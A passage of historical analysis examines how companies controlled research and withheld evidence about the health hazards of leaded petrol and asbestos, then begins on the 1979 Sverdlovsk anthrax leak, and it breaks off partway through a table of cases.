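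W. Gilman Thompson, Standard Oil's consulting physician, told reporters that he did not know what had happened at Bayway and that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest." *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) follows the next few days in the New York papers. Thompson soon confirmed two deaths, but he would not identify the chemical and said that Standard could not tell local doctors what it was either. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on poison gas, named it to the press.

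On 18 May 1924, Thompson and a colleague sent Standard Oil a report describing the symptoms of tetraethyl lead poisoning. The report is quoted in a study by the army's Chemical Warfare Service that the Surgeon General's conference later received. It is the best evidence of concealment in the case, because it shows that Standard had a description of the illness five months before the Bayway deaths. Thompson also chaired the companies' medical committee, which began work that summer by visiting the plants to find out who had already fallen ill or died.

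The Bayway workers had some idea of the danger. They called the additive "loony gas" and held mock funerals for colleagues who volunteered for the better-paid work of making it. But the father of one dead man said the plant's doctors had told his son the work would not hurt him, and the county prosecutor believed many of the men had not known the risk. New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him about the danger either.

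A. R. Lynch, DuPont's former chief surgeon at Deepwater, had treated several hundred cases in one year. He believed they were the first anyone had seen, and he had worked out the order in which the symptoms appeared. Doctors elsewhere badly needed that description. Lynch told the Times that he had not published it because he no longer worked for DuPont.

### Blaming the men

A manager at Bayway thought for 15 minutes, then gave reporters a written statement that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". At a press conference on 30 October, Midgley gave an explanation that lasted longer, blaming "the heedlessness of workers in failing to follow instructions". To show that the additive was safe, he poured a liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose. Kovarik suspects that the liquid was glycerine. Midgley did not mention that he had taken a long holiday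 in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

Some of the press accepted that the workers were partly at fault. Time's *Tetraethyl Lead* suggested that the men had felt no immediate ill effects, grown careless and carried on until it was too late.

The companies' own medical committee listed seven hazards at Bayway, and only one, failure to use protective equipment, was plainly about the workers' conduct. The plant was overcrowded and dusty, and building work went on while it was running. Escaping fumes sometimes forced everyone outside for two or three hours. Three of the men poisoned could not have protected themselves by handling the liquid carefully, because one had been working on a ventilator in the roof and the other two had only walked through the room to reach their own jobs.

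DuPont's engineers saw the danger in advance. According to an internal DuPont history that Kovarik quotes, they visited Bayway in September 1924, were "greatly shocked" and protested, but Standard's staff dismissed their concerns. DuPont then made a serious mistake of its own in its new building at Deepwater. The designers trusted the ventilation, so workers wore no masks as they filled 16 large vessels twice a day through openings 18 inches wide. After the deaths of early 1925, the company spent $60,000 on mechanical changes and a system that replaced the air every 40 seconds.

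Blaming the workers was useful because it made the poisonings look like a discipline problem. Midgley told the conference that tetraethyl lead "becomes dangerous due to carelessness of the men in handling it". He had already told the New York World that General Motors enforced care by firing any man who spilled it on himself. A rule like that also gives workers a strong reason to hide an exposure from the company doctor.

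### The additive and the fuel

Irénée du Pont began his statement of 30 October by saying that tetraethyl lead "should not be confused with ethyl gas", which contained less than 0.1 per cent of it. Standard Oil made the same distinction that day and added that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had sold the fuel for over a year without any reported harm.

The distinction was real, and critics at first missed it. Henderson initially warned that a car with problems on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among passers-by, because General Motors had told him in 1922 that cars would carry the pure additive in a second tank. He corrected himself within days, and from then on he objected that the exhaust of thousands of cars would slowly poison people with lead. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* recounts his prediction in April 1925 that the harm would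 build up so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

The companies used the distinction to treat the deaths as irrelevant to the product. Frank Howard of Standard Oil told the conference about his company's long experience with the additive and mentioned Bayway only in passing. "That was a manufacturing hazard and is not a point of discussion here," he said.

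By then the companies had evidence that the diluted fuel might be harmful. On 1 April their medical committee wrote that animals whose skin touched leaded petrol every day for a few weeks absorbed lead, and that some already showed symptoms of chronic lead poisoning. The committee saw no need to work out the dose. Sales continued for another five weeks, during which drivers and garage workers knew nothing about the findings. The researchers who had done the skin experiments presented them at the conference in May, so the companies did not suppress them.

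Some executives seem to have believed the fuel was safe. Howard described a device on his own car that fed pure tetraethyl lead to the engine through a wick, and said that staff used to wring out such wicks with their bare hands. Someone who suspected that the diluted product was dangerous would hardly have used such a device, although his account also suggests he had learned little from Bayway.

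### The right to approve government research

The companies' strongest evidence that the fuel was safe came from the US Bureau of Mines, a government research agency. General Motors paid for the research, and the Bureau provided the laboratories and lent its name. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz quote the terms of the agreement from the Bureau's files. The terms became stricter in less than a year.

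In September 1923 General Motors asked the Bureau not to issue its usual press and progress reports during the work, for fear of "scare headlines". The Bureau remained fairly free to publish its final conclusions. A new agreement in June 1924 required it to submit all manuscripts to the company before publication "for comment and criticism". In August the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation asked to change this to "for comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau accepted this too.

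Rosner and Markowitz call this a veto, and the wording supports them. Kovarik says that the contract let General Motors control the result as well as the timing. That goes beyond the clauses Rosner and Markowitz quote, because a right to approve a paper is not control over what an experiment finds. They also give no example of the company refusing its approval. But an agency that needs its sponsor's permission to publish bad news has a reason to avoid finding any, and a reader of the published report could not know what the sponsor might have stopped. Asbestos companies later obtained similar power over research they paid for.

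The Bureau's staff were accommodating. One official explained that they avoided the word "lead" even in letters to each other, in case newspapers got hold of one. But in July 1924, months before any report came out, General Motors' Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that the Bureau would find no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

For the main experiment, the Bureau put monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber filled with diluted engine exhaust for three or six hours at a time. It did this 188 times over about eight months and found no symptoms and no stored lead. The Bureau released these results on 31 October 1924, while the Bayway deaths were still front-page news, and the Times' headline the next morning began "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas". Critics objected that the chamber was well ventilated and that the Bureau had not let lead dust build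 up as it would in a street. When the Bureau later repeated the test with five times as much additive in the fuel, some animals of every species stored lead in the six-hour group.

Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health also helped the companies. He wrote of "complete safety" for the public in an editorial that the *American Journal of Public Health* printed unsigned, and he passed the Workers' Health Bureau's private criticisms of the study to the government. He spoke for Ohio at the conference, although Rosner and Markowitz found that he had signed a letter in September 1924 as "Consultant to Ethyl Gasoline Corporation".

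### The conference of May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming had promised a conference on leaded petrol during the winter. The companies' medical committee recorded that someone had "dissuaded" him from holding it until the laboratory work was complete. Cumming said that an earlier meeting would have been premature. The conference took place in Washington on 20 May 1925, and officials, scientists, trade unionists and all the companies attended.

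The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation had already stopped selling the additive on 5 May, after some 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. Rosner and Markowitz date the announcement to the end of the conference, but the transcript shows that sales had stopped two weeks earlier. No federal law would have let Cumming order a halt, so the corporation's president at the time of the decision could present it as voluntary, and its representatives fought hard to keep it voluntary. When two health officials proposed a resolution asking for sales to stop, Howard said the company was inclined to agree but would "object most strenuously to this conference taking such action". The delegates settled for endorsing the company's decision as wise.

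Howard called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil last longer, and said the companies could not let fears make them give it up. Burnham answered that it had been no gift of God to the men it killed. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, made the argument that mattered most for the product. She said a manufacturer might control conditions inside a factory, but nobody could control a whole country. She urged the chemists to find something else.

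The companies had told the public there was no alternative to tetraethyl lead. In April Midgley had said that, as far as science knew, it was the only material that would do the job. Later that year Howard wrote privately to Kettering that petrol blended with benzol, a coal product, was "equal or superior" to Standard's own leaded fuel at preventing knock. Kettering did tell the conference that benzol-type compounds and alcohol worked, but said they could not solve the problem for the great bulk of American petrol. The conference never examined whether cost and supply would have allowed them to.

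Henderson produced letters showing that in March 1922, nearly a year before the first sale, the companies had asked him to investigate the additive. He and other scientists were willing, provided they could work freely. The companies dropped the idea and went to the Bureau of Mines the following year. Avoiding research they could not control comes close to strategic ignorance, but the companies did eventually pay for a study.

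### Seven months and 252 men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts who would report by January on the hazards of "retail distribution and general use". The deaths that had caused the alarm were all outside that scope because they had happened in factories. The Times pointed this out when it published the Deepwater toll in June, and Cumming promised the next day to investigate the factories himself if the committee did not.

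The committee compared five groups of men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati:

- 77 drivers whose cars had used leaded petrol for about two years;
- 36 drivers whose cars used unleaded petrol;
- 57 garage and filling station workers who handled leaded petrol;
- 21 who handled only unleaded petrol;
- 61 men from two factories where lead dust was a known and serious problem.

The Surgeon General's committee found some damage to red blood cells and a slight buildup of lead, but no obvious cases of lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that proper regulations controlled its sale and use.

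Two years was a short time to judge a poison that accumulates in the body, and the sample contained no children. The committee acknowledged much of this, warning that widespread use might create very different conditions and that even slight accumulation of lead might eventually cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It urged Congress to fund continued research under the Surgeon General. One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives.

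Neither recommendation took effect. Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. Robert Kehoe, who represented General Motors on the companies' medical committee and became Ethyl's medical director, took over the research. He wrote that the studies should continue at the industry's expense because the official committee had found no immediate danger. The industry thus relied on the reassuring half of the official finding while controlling the research meant to test it. Relying on the finding alone would not have been concealment.

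### What happened to the dilution argument

The companies were right that drivers would not go mad like the men at Bayway. Diluting a poison 1,300 times makes sudden poisoning much less likely, and no reliable report of such a case among motorists reached the conference. But the total amount of lead still rises as more fuel is sold. In July 1925 Burnham calculated that 15 billion gallons of leaded petrol, the annual sales Standard Oil officials hoped for, would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country's streets. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*.

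The 1926 committee had expected far less lead to reach the air. Its estimate of street exposure relied on a test at Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that about 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that the test engine had run for only 1,000 hours. An engine cannot store lead indefinitely, and Kettering had told the conference that the bromine compound was added to remove it.

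Another error, unnoticed for 40 years, was using men already contaminated with lead as an unexposed comparison group. At the conference, Kehoe had compared urine and faeces from ten men exposed to leaded petrol and ten who were not. To his surprise, all twenty had lead in their bodies, in amounts too similar to support any conclusion. He later argued that lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for a natural background. With a comparison group like Kehoe's, lead would have looked more normal as people absorbed more of it from traffic.

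In the 1970s and 1980s the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked higher lead levels in children to lower IQ. Blood lead levels fell across the population as leaded petrol went out of use. The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls the additive "a catastrophe for global health" that damaged the brains of millions of children and caused adults to die early from heart and kidney disease. The United States banned the sale of leaded petrol for cars in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021, almost 98 years after Frank Durr died at Deepwater.

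## Asbestos: controlling the research and the diagnoses

The men who died at Bayway fell ill so suddenly that their employer could not hide it. An asbestos worker could feel well for ten years while the dust scarred his lungs. By the time he was short of breath, he might have left the company, and he had no particular reason to connect his illness with his work there.

Asbestos fibres do not burn, so manufacturers wove them into cloth, packed them around boilers and pressed them into brake linings. The fibres cause three main diseases. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing steadily harder, usually takes a decade or more to develop. Lung cancer tends to appear later. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, typically follows the first exposure by 20 to 50 years.

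The British government published good figures on asbestosis, the first of these diseases, as early as 1930. Merewether, a doctor in the factory inspectorate, and C. W. Price, an engineer, surveyed 363 asbestos factory workers, and their report went before Parliament that March (Merewether, 1930). They found asbestosis in 26 per cent of the workers. The rate was 80 per cent among those with 20 years or more in the industry and zero among those with less than five. *Report of Barry I. Castleman* gives these results in its history of the medical literature. Castleman, an expert who testifies for workers, wrote the report for a lawsuit.

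A new factory could therefore run for five years without a visible case. Surveys of current employees would miss many later cases because sick people stop working.

Asbestosis was publicly known. American life insurers were already turning asbestos workers away by 1918, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* ran an editorial about the disease in 1928, and at least 60 publications on it had appeared by 1932. The companies could control only the studies they paid for and the X-rays of their own employees.

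### The insurer's survey and the workers' lawyer

At the industry's request, doctors at the insurer Metropolitan Life, led by Anthony Lanza, examined American asbestos workers. They found asbestosis in 53 per cent of those exposed for three or more years. The US Public Health Service published the study in 1935. Science for the People's *Asbestos* complains that this put the government's name on research the industry had started and paid for.

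Lawyers for Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, asked for changes first. Lanza took out the sentence "It is possible for uncomplicated asbestosis to result fatally", according to *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, a podcast sponsored by a law firm for asbestos victims. "Uncomplicated" meant without another illness such as tuberculosis. Without that sentence, a company could more easily blame a worker's death on an infection he might have caught anywhere.

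The cut left in the 53 per cent figure, so American readers could still learn that the disease was common, but they lost an official statement that it could kill by itself. Specialists could learn this elsewhere from Merewether, who reported in 1933 and 1934 that British workers who died with asbestosis had lived to 41 on average, compared with 54 for those with silicosis, a similar disease caused by silica dust. The omission mattered more to factory inspectors and compensation boards that relied on the American report.

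Johns-Manville was also facing lawsuits. *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making* recounts that in 1933 the company settled with eleven workers who had sued over their asbestosis, and their lawyer promised to bring no more cases against it. The settlement hurt colleagues who had not yet been diagnosed, because they lost a lawyer who already knew how to bring such a case and had no trial to read about.

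In January 1935 about 250 people from more than 50 industries met to discuss dust disease. Castleman writes that at this and later meetings, lawyers set out plans to limit claims, including by taking away claimants' right to a trial.

### "The less said about asbestos"

Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings and asbestos textiles. Vandiver Brown was the chief lawyer at Johns-Manville. In autumn 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Simpson whether the magazine could print something about asbestosis, and reminded him that it had stayed silent on the subject at his request.

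On 1 October Simpson wrote to Brown: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." He added that the magazine had been "very decent about not re-printing the English articles". Brown replied two days later that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of extracts from company letters, reproduces both of Simpson's remarks but wrongly calls him the president of Johns-Manville.

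These letters are the best evidence in the case of what the executives intended, because the executives wrote them to each other at the time. They are weaker evidence of what anyone failed to learn, since Simpson himself noted that British trade magazines had run several articles on asbestosis, and *Asbestos* had described the disease in March 1930. The readers who missed this information were mostly managers at other companies that bought or worked with the fibre, few of whom would have subscribed to a British medical journal. Workers depended on those managers to tell them about the disease.

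### Nine companies buy an experiment

Johns-Manville had funded animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York since 1929. In November 1936 Brown arranged a larger programme with the laboratory's director, the pathologist LeRoy Gardner. Nine companies, including Johns-Manville and Raybestos-Manhattan, agreed to fund it at $5,000 a year for about three years.

*Rodarmel v. Pneumo Abex, L.L.C.* (2011), an Appellate Court of Illinois decision, quotes the funding terms from the original letters. The results would be "the property of those who are advancing the required funds", who would decide whether to make them public and, if so, to what extent and in what form. Gardner also had to submit any manuscript for approval, and he accepted these terms within three days.

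General Motors had the right to approve what the Bureau of Mines published about leaded petrol. The asbestos companies had that right over Gardner's research and also owned his findings. Gardner gave up control over his conclusions, whereas METR kept control over its own when it later examined AI developers.

Brown listed five questions for the experiments:

- how much dust it takes to cause asbestosis;
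- whether the disease can develop without an earlier infection;
- whether the scarring continues after exposure stops;
- whether the harm comes from the fibre's shape or from the silicon in it;
- whether "asbestos bodies", the coated fibres found in exposed lungs, help with diagnosis.

These were reasonable questions, and some of the answers could have protected workers. None of the questions concerned cancer, although Lynch and Smith (1935) had reported lung cancer in a man with asbestosis the year before.

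### Eleven mice

In February 1943 Gardner sent Brown an outline of his results, drawn from more than 800 animals. Some of the mice had developed lung tumours.

| Dust the mice breathed | Number of mice | Time in the dust | Share with lung tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-fibre asbestos | 11 | 15 to 24 months | 81.8% |
| Short-fibre asbestos | 22 | up to 12 months | 13.8% |
| Four other dusts | 51 | 10 to 12 months | 1.9% |
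| Four other dusts, including quartz | 143 | 23 to 31 months | 18.8% |

Gardner's arithmetic was careless. His outline lists eight mice with malignant tumours, but the rate he gives, 81.8 per cent, is nine out of eleven. He also wrote that the long-fibre rate was over 16 times the average for comparable mice, but by his own figures it was a little over four times.

Even so, chance alone could hardly explain the result. If asbestos had no effect and mice like these developed tumours at the 18.8 per cent rate in the last row, at least nine out of eleven would develop them in about one of every 90,000 experiments.

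The serious problem was that Gardner had unintentionally used a strain of white mice that develop tumours for no apparent reason, as he told Brown. He had no unexposed mice of the same strain and age for comparison, and too few of his mice had lived long enough. Guinea pigs, rabbits, rats, cats and dogs that breathed asbestos for two or three years had shown no increase in tumours. He called the evidence "suggestive but not conclusive".

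He still took it seriously, writing that the question of cancer now seemed "more significant than I had previously imagined". He proposed to leave it out of the main report and spend two or three years studying it properly. That March he asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000. He planned to breed cancer-prone mice and split each litter among three groups of about 500 animals, which would breathe clean air, quartz dust or asbestos dust. This design would have removed the main weakness of the first result.

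The institute's committee turned him down in January 1944. Its expert on lung tumours in mice, a Dr Murphy, said that some strains had natural rates of 50 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, nine or more of eleven mice would develop tumours 62 per cent of the time without asbestos. Murphy was right that the experiment could not show whether asbestos had caused the tumours. But the committee was deciding whether to fund a better experiment with 500 controls, so the lack of a control group in the first one was a strange reason to refuse. Members also doubted that Saranac was the right place for cancer research.

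In April 1946, Gardner also asked Johns-Manville to let his laboratory review all of its employees' chest X-rays, and said he hoped to have the chance before he died. The court found no record of a reply, and he died that October. If the company refused because it feared what he would find, that would be strategic ignorance, but a missing reply does not prove that it refused for that reason.

The same letter makes it harder to say that Gardner discovered the cancer risk and his sponsors buried the discovery. He told Johns-Manville that he thought the link was mistaken, because X-rays of people employed in the industry had shown no excess of lung cancer. The cancer took so long to develop that men who had it had usually retired or become too ill to work, so it was easy to overlook that the X-rays did not include them.

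### A lunch in November 1948

On 30 September 1948, Saranac sent the sponsors a report on Gardner's experiments. Paragraph 92, headed "Neoplasm" (a new growth of tissue), described the high rate of lung cancer that Gardner had reported in the mice. It added that in his experimental notes he had called the growths adenomas, which are benign. The laboratory was re-examining the slides and promised a supplement.

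That October, Keasbey & Mattison (1948), one of the nine sponsors, wrote to Brown that the report was confidential and belonged to the sponsors. The company described the tumour experiments as inconclusive and asked for all of paragraph 92 to be removed.

Company representatives met over lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom on 11 November. The next day Brown reported their unanimous view that every reference to cancer and tumours should be removed. He gave three reasons, all accurate: the experiments had not been designed to study cancer, some of the mice were prone to tumours, and Gardner himself had advised leaving the subject for a separate study. The group also wanted a passage on pneumonia in the animals changed to stress the doubts about whether dust had caused it.

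Brown then asked American Brakeblok, a brake-lining maker that had sent no one to the lunch, to return its copy of the draft. He said the companies' representatives all thought it "most unwise" to leave drafts in circulation if the published version would differ much from them. A scientific weakness in the mouse experiment would not explain that request.

The paper came out in January 1951 without the tumour findings or paragraph 92. A footnote described it as a complete survey of the whole experimental investigation, so readers had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

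The judges in Illinois believed that the draft discussed at the lunch, "Asbestos Pneumoconiosis", was a separate document, since lost. Keasbey & Mattison's letter uses that title for the report of 30 September and cites paragraph 92 by number, so the draft was almost certainly that report. The sponsors had therefore removed a cautious passage that already admitted most of the weaknesses they complained about. Cancer researchers lost a lead they could have checked with better mice, and doctors who treated asbestos workers lost a reason to look for tumours.

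When Gardner advised omitting the cancer findings, he assumed that someone would do the separate study. By 1948 the National Cancer Institute had refused to fund it and Gardner had died. Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor, visited Saranac in 1949 and later became its director. In *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (1995), he says that the laboratory ran a version of the study between 1951 and 1954, and that the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association paid for it.

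After 14 months, 9.5 per cent of 179 mice in asbestos dust had tumours, compared with 5.5 per cent of 181 mice in clean air. Chance would produce a gap that large, about 17 mice against 10, roughly one time in seven. Schepers, writing some 40 years later, says that by the end of the study the exposed mice had 5.7 times the risk, but he also says that the previous director had taken the slides. Nobody published the study. If his figure is right, this omission was more serious than the deletion of 1948, because the study had the controls that Gardner's lacked.

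### X-rays the workers never saw

In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor in Quebec, wrote a memorandum about men whose X-rays showed asbestosis but who could still work. He advised that such a man "should not be told of his condition", so that he could live and work in peace and the company could go on using his experience.

Smith may partly have meant this as a kindness. Doctors had no cure, and the radiologist Sparks had reported in 1931 that some patients got worse even after they left the dust. But the British survey had shown that disease increased with dust exposure, and the Saranac report that Johns-Manville received a few months before Smith's memorandum concluded that lung damage was limited once exposure stopped. A man who knew his diagnosis could have asked for a less dusty job or claimed compensation. Smith's advice took those choices away and let the company benefit from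 his ignorance.

Charles Roemer, who had worked for another sponsor, Unarco, gave a harsher account in 1984. According to the law firm Baron & Budd, he testified that at a meeting in the early 1940s, one of the Brown brothers, who were Johns-Manville's president and its chief lawyer, mocked Unarco for telling employees they had asbestosis. Roemer said he asked whether Brown would let them work until they dropped dead, and Brown answered, "Yes. We save a lot of money that way."

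Roemer was recalling a conversation from about 40 years earlier and could not say which brother had spoken, so his exact wording is weak evidence. Smith's memorandum supports his account of the practice but not of the motive. If Roemer's account is broadly right, Unarco did tell at least some of its workers, so each company chose for itself whether to tell them.

Bendix, which made brakes from Johns-Manville fibre, also withheld such results. Evidence in the Illinois case showed that it X-rayed its employees and kept the films confidential even from them. It spent $20 million on a machine to test the stopping power of brakes, but nothing on research into the health effects of asbestos.

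### How the letters came out

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the first big legal defeat for asbestos manufacturers, a federal appeals court held them liable for failing to warn Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The court judged them by what an expert in their field would have known, so the case could rest on published medical literature and did not depend on any secret document. Borel had worked for insulation contractors, so workers' compensation did not stop him from suing the companies that made the materials. Thousands of similar suits followed.

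*Winning the Battle but Losing the War* (1974) had already accused the asbestos industry of using medical research to minimise the problem and shift the blame. Proof of intent came in 1977, when lawyers for workers obtained Simpson's papers. He had kept letters and memoranda from the 1930s and 1940s in a vault, in a file marked "DUST". The letter of October 1935 was there for 42 years, according to *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*, from *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*. The evidence survived because businessmen of the time routinely kept carbon copies of everything. Juries could now read what the executives had written to each other, which made it easier to argue for punitive damages.

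Workers' compensation usually barred the producers' own employees from suing them. Reba Rudkin worked at Johns-Manville's plant in Pittsburg, California, for 29 years, starting in 1946. He alleged that the company had known since 1924 that asbestos was dangerous, had told him it was safe, and had hidden his illness from him, from the doctors it hired to examine him and from the state. He died of lung cancer while the case was under way.

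The Supreme Court of California's *Johns-Manville Products Corp. v. Superior Court* (1980) let part of his claim go ahead. The judges had to assume that his allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. The court divided his injury in two:

- For catching the disease, Rudkin could claim only workers' compensation, even if the company had knowingly hidden the danger. Serious and wilful misconduct by an employer raised the payment by half, up to an extra $10,000.
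- For any worsening of the disease because the company hid it from him after he fell ill, he could sue, and a jury could award punitive damages.

So an employer in California still faced only a capped penalty for concealing a hazard from a healthy worker, and could be sued only if it concealed an illness.

Two dissenting judges raised the strong objection that employers who X-rayed their workers now risked punitive damages, while those who never examined anybody did not. Justice Clark asked whether employers would "try to remain ignorant of employees' health problems" and drop their medical programmes. The majority did not answer this directly. It expected few such suits because it could not believe that many employers would hide both a worker's illness and its cause, although Smith had recommended almost exactly that in 1949. The Supreme Court of California said in a later case that an employer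 who knows a worker has caught a disease on the job must tell him, even if it has never lied about it, but this duty too begins only when the employer knows.

In August 1982 the company, by then called Manville Corporation, filed for bankruptcy. It was still profitable, but it faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected many more. The filing froze the suits. Manville emerged from bankruptcy in 1988 after setting up a trust to pay victims. But the trust soon ran short of money and cut most payments to a fraction of what it had promised. By 2017, 100 or more companies had filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos.

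Simpson wrote his letter in 1935, 47 years before the filing, and neither he nor Brown was still around in 1982 to pay what was owed. At the discount rate used in the earlier worked examples, a dollar owed in 1982 was worth about nine cents in 1935.

### What the industry hid and what others ignored

Historians and scientists still disagree about how much the companies concealed, particularly about cancer. Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concludes that the industry and many of its insurers "systematically developed and then suppressed" evidence that asbestos caused cancer. The 2014 article *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and denies that the link was ever in legitimate scientific dispute. The historians Jock McCulloch and Geoffrey Tweedale, in *Defending the Indefensible* (2008), also blame the industry's long survival on its efforts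 to suppress and contest the medical evidence.

The epidemiologist Philip Enterline was the main sceptic about Saranac. He wrote in 1988 that researchers had mostly considered the early animal studies negative, and that the first positive one appeared in 1967. In 1993 he questioned whether Gardner had found anything more than the benign growths that some mice develop anyway.

The published record contradicts Enterline. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes an experiment, published in 1941, in which the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge produced lung tumours in mice with inhaled asbestos. American doctors could have known about it, because a 1949 editorial in their medical association's journal, *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung*, cited the experiment and called lung cancer a "probable occupational hazard" for asbestos workers. The editorial appeared after the lunch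 in the Johns-Manville boardroom and before the 1951 paper. The sponsors were withholding a second animal result, from a better-known laboratory.

Schepers answered Enterline in 1995 by printing Gardner's handwritten notes on each mouse. One mouse had a large cancer in its left lung that had spread to the liver and spleen. Gardner labelled another mouse's tumour a fibrosarcoma, which is malignant, but added a question mark. A third mouse had a lung tumour and many masses in its abdomen. He described most of the other tumours as adenomas or something close to them. Paragraph 92 therefore wrongly implied that his notes recorded only benign growths, and Enterline's doubt goes too far. But Schepers also goes too far when he writes that most of the tumours were truly malignant, because the notes clearly support only one malignant tumour and make two more plausible.

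His memories are harder to use. He says he found the mouse slides at Saranac in 1949 and that they were gone when he came back about a month later. In a file marked "Quebec Asbestos Workers" he saw records of nine human lung cancers and two mesotheliomas. The mining association's lawyer told him of carrying these records to Gardner by hand between 1944 and 1946. The association's clinic doctors knew of only six cancers because they looked after current employees, while the lawyer was collecting retired men's cases.

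If this account is accurate, a lawyer understood the disease better than the company doctors did and was keeping what he knew from them, which would be worse than anything in the Saranac letters. Parts of the account fit the documents, such as the sponsors' anxiety about stray copies, but others fit badly. Schepers dates Gardner's collection of human cases to as early as 1942 in one passage and to between 1944 and 1946 in another, and in April 1946 Gardner was still telling Johns-Manville that he doubted the link.

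The Illinois judges heard the opposite case in *Rodarmel*. Juanita Rodarmel had mesothelioma because her first husband brought asbestos home on his clothes from Unarco's factory in the 1950s. A jury found that Bendix and the owner of American Brakeblok had conspired with other companies to hide the danger, and awarded her and her second husband $2 million in compensation and $500,000 in punitive damages.

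The appeal court reversed this in 2011. It readily accepted that the sponsors had selfish reasons for cutting the tumour findings, but held that it "cannot be unlawful to suppress information that apparently is devoid of significance". This overruled the court's own decision of 2000, which had treated the deletion as evidence of a conspiracy. Castleman had testified for Rodarmel that publishing the findings would have gone a long way towards settling that asbestos caused cancer. The judges doubted that he was qualified to say so, and he had stressed how much animal experiments depend on proper controls. They gave more weight to Philip Pratt, the pathologist who wrote paragraph 92 and re-examined the slides. In 1996, recalling events from nearly half a century before, Pratt testified that leaving cancer out of the paper had been scientifically correct.

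The court ruled on whether there was an unlawful agreement, which is a narrower question than whether the companies concealed a hazard. It also required evidence that asbestos caused cancer, but much weaker evidence can still be worth sharing with people who breathe the dust every day.

In the same years, published evidence linking asbestos to lung cancer in people was growing. In his lecture *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, the epidemiologist Richard Doll recalled that Lynch and Smith's 1935 case had attracted little attention. Germany began to compensate asbestos workers for lung cancer in 1943. Merewether then reported lung cancer in 31 of 235 post-mortems on people with asbestosis, or 13.2 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for silicosis. Doll's own 1955 study followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years where they might have breathed asbestos. Eleven died of lung cancer,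 when he would have expected fewer than one.

The claim that there was never a real dispute about cancer is therefore not true of the whole period. Gardner, an informed and apparently honest scientist, doubted the link in 1946. By 1949 doubt was harder to defend, and after 1955 it was unreasonable. The sponsors' deletion probably delayed acceptance a little in the United States. It doesn't explain why American doctors and officials did so little with the British and German evidence they had, or why the government took decades to act on asbestosis, which nobody seriously disputed after 1930.

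Irving Selikoff, the doctor whose studies in the 1960s showed how many insulation workers were dying, remarked that "Expert knowledge is different from common knowledge", as SourceWatch quotes him. A textile worker did not read *The Lancet*, and he could not have learned from it what his own X-ray showed. The withheld diagnoses are the clearest concealment in the case because the company doctor knew, the patient didn't, and no outsider could have told him.

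The companies stayed silent even after the scientific doubt was gone. In October 1968 Johns-Manville began labelling its bags of fibre with a warning that breathing the material over long periods "may be harmful". The label did not mention cancer, although three months later the company sent Bendix a paper that named all three diseases. A Bendix manager first responded to the label by asking the medical director for "rebuttal to questions the employees might raise". In 1975 a federal inspector asked workers at a brake plant in Winchester, Virginia, what they knew about asbestos. Most said that warning labels had appeared on the mixing boxes one day and that nobody had explained why.

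## Sverdlovsk: a false cause and confiscated records

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. The wind carried them over an army base, a district of small houses and a ceramics factory, and two days later people began to fall ill. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat for as long as the Soviet Union existed. The state ran the hospitals, the newspapers and the secret police, so it had more control over the evidence than Johns-Manville, which could hide a worker's X-ray from him but could not stop another doctor from taking a new one.

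Anthrax bacteria mainly infect grazing animals. Outside a body they form spores that can survive in soil for many years. People usually catch anthrax by handling infected animals, which causes a skin sore that tends to heal. Swallowing or inhaling spores is far more dangerous, because the bacteria can spread through the blood and release a toxin that usually kills the patient unless doctors treat the infection early.

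In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues identified 77 people who caught anthrax, 66 of whom died. To count the deaths, they started with 68 names on a list the Russian government had used to compensate families, added one unidentified man, and removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support the diagnosis. Soviet physicians had earlier reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The team could trace only 11 survivors, so its case total is probably too low.

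### Mostly neighbours

| Group | Known cases | People there |
|---|---|---|
| Compound 19: five residents and one employee who lived elsewhere | 6 | about 5,000 residents |
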